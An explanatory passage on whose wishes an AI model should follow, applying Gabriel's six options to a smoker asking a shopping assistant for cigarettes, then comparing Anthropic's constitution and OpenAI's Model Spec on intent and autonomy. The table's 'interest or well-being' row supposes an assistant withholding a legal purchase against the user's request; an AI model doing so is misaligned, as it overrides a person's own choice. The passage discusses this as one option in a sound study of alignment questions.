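Writers on AI have drawn up similar lists of what an assistant could follow. The philosopher Iason Gabriel gave six possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The table applies them to a user who tells a shopping assistant that he is giving up smoking and later asks it to order cigarettes.

| What the assistant follows | What it would do |
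|---|---|
| Instructions | Order cigarettes |
| Expressed intentions | Order his usual brand, even if he forgot to name it |
| Revealed preferences | Order them, since he has bought them every week for years |
| Informed preferences | Order them only if he would still want them with the facts and a clear head |
| Interest or well-being | Leave them out |
| Values | Whatever is morally right, which might mean respecting his choice |

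Gabriel argued that the central task is to find fair ways to decide which values an AI system should follow, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Alignment Dialogues* that a record of what someone has done cannot include the things he wants to start doing but hasn't yet. An assistant that learned only from the smoker's purchases would help him to keep smoking.

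They suggest that the assistant should talk to the user instead, and give an invented example. John asked an assistant to remind him to exercise, but now says he doesn't like the schedule. The assistant asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says no, he just wants more variety, so the assistant adds swimming. With one question, it has learned that John still has the same goal but needs a different way to reach it.

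In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals behind them and the standards that users leave unstated. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term well-being. When a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of that person's autonomy. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

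The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, likewise tell a model to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. A model may think about a user's long-term goals, but it must not pursue them in ways that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, it can advise a user on how to deal with a difficult colleague, but it must not message the colleague unless told to.

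Both companies therefore want their assistants to look beyond the literal request, and both limit how an assistant may act on what it infers. Anthropic is more explicit about well-being, while OpenAI more clearly restricts acting on unstated goals. For the user who orders cigarettes, both sets of rules seem to favour reminding him of his resolution and then letting him decide. Neither company says exactly how much his well-being should count if he still wants them.
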